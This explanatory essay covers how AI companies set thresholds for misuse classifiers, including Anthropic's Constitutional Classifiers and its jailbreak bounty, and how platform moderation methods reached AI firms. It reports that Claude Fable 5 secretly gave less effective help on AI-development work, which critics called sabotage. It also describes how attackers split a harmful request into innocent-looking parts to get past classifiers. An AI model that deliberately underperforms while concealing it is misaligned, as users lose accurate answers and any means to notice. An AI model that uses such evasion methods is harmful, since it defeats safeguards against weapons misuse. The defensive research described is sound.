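Violent content is the category where Meta itself links exposure to its enforcement settings. Besides the rise in early 2025, Meta reported that violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% at the end of that year, after it adjusted its detection software. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had risen again, to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of such events from that of a change in thresholds.

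Meta banned suspected scam advertisers only when it was more than 95% certain of fraud. If it had applied the same threshold to ordinary posts, and its scores were calibrated, more than 95% of its removals should have been correct. Its precision was 91%, which suggests that it removed many posts on weaker evidence than it required for those bans. Part of the gap is reasonable, because losing an account is worse than losing a post. Some wrongful removals were also reviewers' errors, unrelated to any threshold.

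### Rules that generate their own examples

Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, methods of getting round a chatbot's safeguards that work on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them without waiting for real examples:

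1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Software rewrites these in other languages, other words and the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
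4. Anthropic trains one classifier to check what users send and another to check Claude's answers, adding harmless examples collected from contractors.

OpenAI had also used a model to write examples for its 2022 filter, but got its largest gains from labelled production traffic. Anthropic used no production traffic in its harmless examples. When a new danger appears, its staff can revise the constitution and generate new training data. Listing permitted content also limits over-refusal, because it teaches the classifier what not to block.

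The classifier that checks answers updates its score after every token and stops the answer once the score passes the threshold. It has to act early because it cannot take back words the user has already read.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours. Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but this was because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

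This early version was far too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. It showed that a filter could resist determined attackers, but not that people would want to use the filtered model.

### Capping the false alarms

For the next version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues set limits on false alarms instead of estimating *C*₁ and *C*₂. One limit allowed no more than 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Google's ad team had similarly fixed the precision it needed before trying to increase recall. Such a limit still implies a ratio of *C*₁ to *C*₂, but the company does not have to state it.

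With a constitution limited to chemical weapons, the new classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Classifiers built with the same method and the broader weapons constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. People spent thousands of hours attacking the early version, but they had not tested either of these versions, which had the low refusal rates, in the same way.

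Further attacks showed that when questions and answers were checked separately, an attacker could make each look innocent by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built classifiers that read the two together, and then used a cascade to reduce the computation required. They compared four systems. A "serious weakness" in this comparison is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the normal detail.

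| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| The same, in two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version, with a linear first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues' final system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the older design. This like-for-like improvement is much smaller than the apparent sevenfold improvement over the 0.38% from 2025, the figure they use for comparison. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. The reduction in compute is more impressive. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new ones would add less than 1%.

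The evidence on security is weaker than it appears in the table. With one weakness found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system. More reassuringly, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Experts working outside the reward programme had found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and much effort.

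### When a miss could be catastrophic

The threshold rule explains why Anthropic accepts false alarms that Meta would not.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a wrongful action | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One-nineteenth as bad (Meta's scam bans) | 95% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 9,999 times as bad | 0.01% |

Help with a weapon could in principle contribute to thousands of deaths, which is far worse than the ruin a scam can bring to its victim. Anthropic also cannot take back an answer it has given, whereas a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

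Suppose one request in a million is a real attempt to get such help, and the classifiers catch 95% of these attempts. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, they refuse 500 requests per million, of which about one is dangerous. Their precision is about 0.2%, compared with Meta's 91%. Using them still makes sense if a miss is more than about 525 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is easy to believe if the miss could contribute to a mass killing.

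*C*₂ should be lower than the full harm of a catastrophe, however, because one answer rarely gives an attacker everything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a weapon that takes many steps to make. They assume that an attacker who sometimes gets past the safeguards has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs detailed answers to ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would make every step easy. In practice, the steps would not be independent, since a trick that works on one may well work on another.

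Calibration is also harder to check at very low thresholds. To confirm that requests scored at 0.01% are dangerous one time in 10,000, a company would need to label tens of thousands of them and recognise the few real cases. This is a practical reason to cap false alarms and pay people to attack the system instead of relying on the formula.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company can also make false alarms less harmful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer some of the requests that the safeguards flagged. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a refusal, the threshold is 1%. If an answer from the weaker model is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The weaker model must also be unable to give dangerous help, or switching to it would not prevent the harm.

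Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards also covered subjects such as hacking.

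One safeguard went further and had Fable 5 give less effective help, without telling the user, when it detected work on building advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Facebook had good reason to hide its countermeasures from spammers, but a hidden false alarm is worse for an honest user than a visible one, because the user may trust a bad answer and would not know to complain. Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days and admitted to "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), who would have preferred it to drop the restriction altogether.

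Anthropic then tightened some of its other filters and loosened others. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July the company added a classifier that blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

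Some false alarms also cost users money. Anthropic charges customers for certain requests even when a classifier blocks them before any answer appears, according to its help page. The categories are biology, building advanced language models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose these categories to disrupt coordinated attacks, and says they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

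A developer that knows who is asking can set different refusal thresholds for different people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable, which anyone can use, has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A question about a virus is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a vetted laboratory, and refusing it does more harm, so both *p* and *C*₁ favour answering.

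### Holding back a whole model

At the extreme, the threshold rule can mean refusing everyone. If one request in a million is dangerous and a miss is more than a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even an average request is above the threshold. A better classifier can prevent this by identifying most requests as much safer than average, so that they fall below the threshold and are answered.

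In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. The company wanted its safety measures to keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei attributes the pause to the company's misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

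A more capable model raises *C*₂, so a classifier that was good enough for the last model may not be for the next. The pause also inconveniences harmless users less than a refusal would, because they can keep using the models Anthropic has already released. In effect, the company is sending everyone's requests to a weaker model until its filters can identify the requests that should go there.

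## How the methods reached AI companies

Meta and Anthropic could easily have worked out their thresholds separately, because the reasoning requires only a judgement about how bad each mistake is. Outsiders can partly trace the histories of other methods. A few experienced people moved from platforms to AI companies, and some suppliers have worked for both. Ideas also moved between the two fields, because researchers worried about advanced AI were studying recommender systems before ChatGPT existed.

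### People who changed employers

Ben Nimmo, who investigates covert propaganda, is the clearest example of someone bringing these methods to an AI company. According to OpenAI, he co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, led investigations at the research company Graphika and was Meta's global lead for threat intelligence. He joined OpenAI in February 2024. Sun Journal reports that many people saw his appointment as an attempt to avoid the platforms' mistakes in earlier elections, though he was one of only a handful of staff working full-time on threat investigations.

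That May, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The Record reported that none of the operations scored above 2 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. OpenAI was still using the scale in 2026. This is good evidence that Nimmo brought a method to OpenAI, but he developed it as an outside researcher, before he worked at Meta. The link to Meta's own practice is weaker. WFDD notes that Meta had published its quarterly threat report, with similar findings, the day before OpenAI's report.

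At OpenAI, Dave Willner tried to use GPT-4 to solve a problem he knew from Facebook, the inconsistency of human moderators. He had been on Facebook's original team of moderators and then built Airbnb's community policy team. After leaving OpenAI, he worked at Stanford on smaller models for moderating content with Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run civic integrity at Meta. In the talk published by Iyer, Willner compares moderating with GPT-4 to "going to a grocery store in a Ferrari", which works but is expensive, and most people don't have a Ferrari.

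Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's career covers more of this history than anyone else's here. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he describes working on the relevance of Bing's ads from 2009, then spending ten years at Facebook and two at LinkedIn. According to Partnership on AI, he built Facebook's applied machine learning team, which created the software platform behind all the company's products that use AI.

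Candela joined OpenAI to study how people interact with AI, and in July 2024 took over its preparedness team. The team tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether someone could use a model to create a new biological weapon or whether a model could develop goals that people can't control. He held the post for less than a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Candela was closely involved in preparing the next version of OpenAI's framework for managing these risks. He then spent three months as an intern, writing code to evaluate answers about health, before becoming head of recruiting.

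Candela says he liked the preparedness team's quantitative approach, which replaced "vibe-based discussions" with tests. He does not trace the tests to his years in advertising and ranking, though an engineer with that background might well prefer numbers. He also co-wrote the Bing study that OpenAI's researchers cite in their work on forecasting misbehaviour. He had moved to recruiting before OpenAI released the models in that research, so the citation is better evidence than his career of a link between platform work and AI safety.

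There is less evidence of what Chloé Bakalar brought from Meta. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that she spent six years there, developing its AI ethics programmes and applying them to Facebook and Instagram. From August 2025 to July 2026 she led AI ethics at OpenAI, where she worked on model development, people's relationships with AI and the debate over machine consciousness. According to a person familiar with her role, she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced. OpenAI said that several research teams share responsibility for ethics.

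波波夫 (2026) writes in a Chinese-language essay, *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists"), that Bakalar joined Facebook's responsible AI team in 2019, when Candela was one of its leaders. 波波夫 credits her with a checklist that engineers used before launching a product. Meta never published the checklist, and the detailed version in the essay is 波波夫's own reconstruction, so outsiders cannot compare the original with anything at OpenAI.

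Some hires are weak evidence that moderation methods reached AI companies. Irina Kofman spent five years at Meta and first worked on safety and preparedness at OpenAI, but Ding's *OpenAI hires former Meta executive to lead strategic initiatives* describes her speciality at Meta as generative AI products. AI companies can also hire from one another. OpenAI later gave Candela's old preparedness job to Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

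People who built the platforms' products also moved to AI companies. Kevin Weil, who had run product development at Instagram and Twitter, became OpenAI's chief product officer and left the company in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Such people could bring methods for increasing use as well as reducing harm.

The researcher Zoë Hitzig thinks OpenAI is copying the platforms' commercial mistakes. She resigned in February 2026, after the company introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, and published an essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she does not object to advertising itself, but fears OpenAI has lost interest in some of the larger problems AI creates for society.

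### Suppliers and professional bodies

A supplier that worked for both platforms and AI companies could pass methods between them. Sama labelled text for OpenAI and moderated posts for Facebook, but the published accounts do not show that Facebook's rules or training materials reached OpenAI through Sama.

Former platform employees have also founded companies that sell safety services for chatbots. One is Moonbounce, whose software sits between the user and the chatbot and enforces a customer's rules. In AIChief's *Ex-Facebook insider builds AI content rules*, Moonbounce's founder, Levenson, argues that a separate checker can focus on the rules because it does not have to keep track of tens of thousands of tokens of earlier conversation. However, a checker that sees too little context may miss a harmful request split into innocent-looking parts. Levenson also hopes to rewrite users' prompts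 to steer a chatbot towards more helpful answers, which goes further than removing a post.

Forum AI sells evaluations of chatbots' answers on subjects such as politics and mental health. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), Brown founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta.

The Trust and Safety Professional Association gives people in both industries a place to compare their work. Kelley and colleagues draw on its job descriptions when they note the overlap between trust and safety work and responsible AI. Its conference, TrustCon, brings platform staff together with people who build safety tools. For example, Rodericks's *From 3M to 44M* lists a 2025 panel there with ROOST on an "open source safety stack". The guide that OpenAI and ROOST wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard is stronger evidence of cooperation than a panel, which shows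 only that people met, though in that case a method was moving from an AI company to the platforms.

Platforms also share perceptual hashes through industry bodies. These are short digital fingerprints that stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters an image, so platforms can use them to find copies of known material. Kelley and colleagues report that by early 2024, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism held more than 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 images, videos and texts. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children shares hashes of child abuse images in the same way. An AI company can check uploads against these databases, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match.

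### Recommender systems as an alignment problem

Some researchers who feared that future AI might pursue the wrong goals saw recommender systems as an existing example of the problem. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon (2019), urged people interested in AI safety to work on these systems. Facebook and YouTube were putting enormous effort into raising clicks and time spent, which Vendrov and Nixon thought were only weakly related to what users cared about. They wanted recommendations to reflect what people would choose with more information and more time to think.

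Their main argument was that this work would also help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can. Recommender systems and AGI both have to learn from imperfect human feedback, understand goals that people describe in ordinary language, and explain their own choices. Intelligence agencies and companies trying to improve their search rankings also attack recommender systems, with far greater resources than any internal test team has. Because so many people use recommender systems, researchers could find out quickly whether an idea worked.

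Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate the benefit. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. They guessed that making recommender systems serve their users well would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI problem, so

reduction in AI risk = 1% × (1% to 10%) = 0.01% to 0.1%.

Neither input has much evidence behind it, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence the figures meant anything.

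They also considered how the work might do harm. Better recommendations might lead people to trust AI too much and give more power to systems on which the same methods no longer worked. A company that can reduce anger in a feed can also increase it, and even well-meant filtering could suppress justified anger, such as anger at the government's failures during Hurricane Katrina. Another objection is that companies may fix their recommender systems anyway once it becomes profitable, leaving outside researchers with little to add.

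In 2021 the two added a note conceding that the evidence for specific harms from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument did not depend on that evidence. This is true of the technical overlap, but their claim of a direct benefit to users is less convincing if the evidence of harm is weak.

Jonathan Stray developed the idea with Vendrov, Nixon and others in *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021). He also led *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), with co-authors from both fields, including Alon Halevy, who had described Facebook's integrity systems, and the alignment researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell. These papers show contact between the fields, but the researchers were mostly applying ideas from AI safety to platforms, the opposite direction from the staff moves.

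### Methods from outside the platforms

Several central methods in AI safety originated outside the large platforms' work on ranking, advertising and content moderation. Learning a reward from people's preferences, for example, came to chatbots through research on robots and games, with some influence from web search.

Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, came from military exercises and computer security. Vendrov and Nixon listed it in 2019 among the proposed ways to make advanced AI robust. Platforms had less need to hire people to attack their systems because spammers already did so every day. An AI company, however, needs to know whether its safeguards work before someone tries to use its model to build a weapon.

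A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of AI safety cases took the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a serious accident is too costly to learn from by trial and error. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. To argue that a chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, a company might try to show that:

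- the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge;
- its filters stop attempts to obtain the rest;
- staff would notice and close any gap in the filters before someone could use it to finish a weapon.

A reviewer then looks for weak evidence and for possibilities the argument leaves out, such as someone stealing the model and running it without the filters. Measuring prevalence cannot replace this kind of argument, because a measured prevalence of zero would offer little reassurance if the first case could kill thousands of people.

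### The views of people who know both fields

Willner makes the strongest claim for continuity, telling his audience that current ways of controlling AI models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation. He argues that, apart from training, the safeguards amount to moderating the model's inputs and outputs. His account describes the filters well but is less convincing as a history of training, since preference learning largely came from elsewhere.

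A colleague of Goldfarb's who used to work on Meta's generative-AI safety team writes in Forum AI's essay on "speed-running" moderation that the platforms' experience is partly a warning. Platforms spent fifteen years arguing about whether posts should stay up, but they could at least set different standards for different parts of the service, intervening more with posts they recommended to strangers than with posts from accounts users had chosen to follow. A chatbot writes, selects and recommends its answer all at once, so its developer has to decide what a good answer would be.

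The essay therefore recommends putting most effort into training, using input checks mainly to understand the user's situation, and keeping output filters as a last resort. Forum AI's evaluations are meant to help with that training, so the company has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice may still be right for disputed questions about politics or health, but it is harder to accept for weapons, where a strict filter is worth the false alarms.

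Antonina Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok before joining the French Center for AI Safety. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), she finds that people in trust and safety and in AI safety often hold separate conversations about similar problems. She fears that AI companies will repeat the platforms' delays. The platforms, for instance, set up their shared terrorism database only after years of Islamic State propaganda. She wants companies to assess risks before building a product, include specialists such as child development experts in their teams, and involve the people most likely to be harmed.

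Vykhrest bases this on her experience and does not measure how much the two groups cite or hire each other. The careers of Willner, Nimmo and Bakalar show that the groups are not completely separate, and Vykhrest herself credits OpenAI and Anthropic with having subject experts on their safety teams. But those three worked on policy, investigations and ethics, the parts of an AI company closest to their old jobs, so her description may fit technical alignment research better.

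Two members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, think AI companies have not borrowed enough from social media platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) want chatbot users to be able to dispute false or harmful answers and, in severe cases, reach a person. They also call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin". Meta's policy for its AI was just over three pages, compared with about 80 for its social networks, and OpenAI's was just over 1,000 words. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those policies mainly tell users what they may do, and AI companies write separate guidelines for their models' behaviour that serve some of the same purposes as a platform's content rules.

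### The censorship objection

Critics of content moderation see the same continuity as a danger. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that people who once tried to control speech on social media are now gaining power over the systems that answer people's questions. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, also objects to proposals to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies.

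Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested alternatives to either banning Donald Trump from Facebook or fully restoring his account, such as delaying his posts for seven days or requiring readers to pass a comprehension test before seeing posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee advising on applications for ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Ovadya therefore moved between the debates over content moderation and AI rules, but this doesn't show that he influenced ChatGPT's answers.

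The Foundation bases its case against METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, on the support of METR's chief executive for open borders and on METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets much of its funding from the US government. Neither fact shows that METR's tests are politically biased. The Foundation's broader worry is more serious, because whoever defines "safe" could influence what millions of people read.

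*AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes early signs of this problem. ChatGPT refused to write a positive poem about Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden, which led to complaints about "woke AI". The image generator Midjourney blocked the word "cervix" to try to prevent sexual images. Gahntz proposes that companies publish their rules and consider reporting how often, and why, they reject requests. Outsiders could then look for political bias without having to infer it from a few examples.

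Forum AI's essay suggests another reply, which is that a chatbot has to give some answer, whereas a platform can leave a post alone, and the chatbot's developer influences that answer even without a safety team. To judge answers on disputed subjects, Forum AI has recruited prominent people from both main US parties, including former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, a Democrat, and former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Republican. This may reduce partisan bias, but two parties can agree on something false, and many disputes do not divide along party lines.

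Carozza and Nossel would base limits on speech on international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses to decide when preventing serious and imminent harm justifies a restriction. That standard could justify refusing to help someone plan an attack, but not refusing to praise a particular politician. Applying it would still require judgement. Willner concedes that the same software can be used for censorship and surveillance. He expects disputes over values to grow as classifiers improve, because companies will be able to enforce their chosen rules more precisely.
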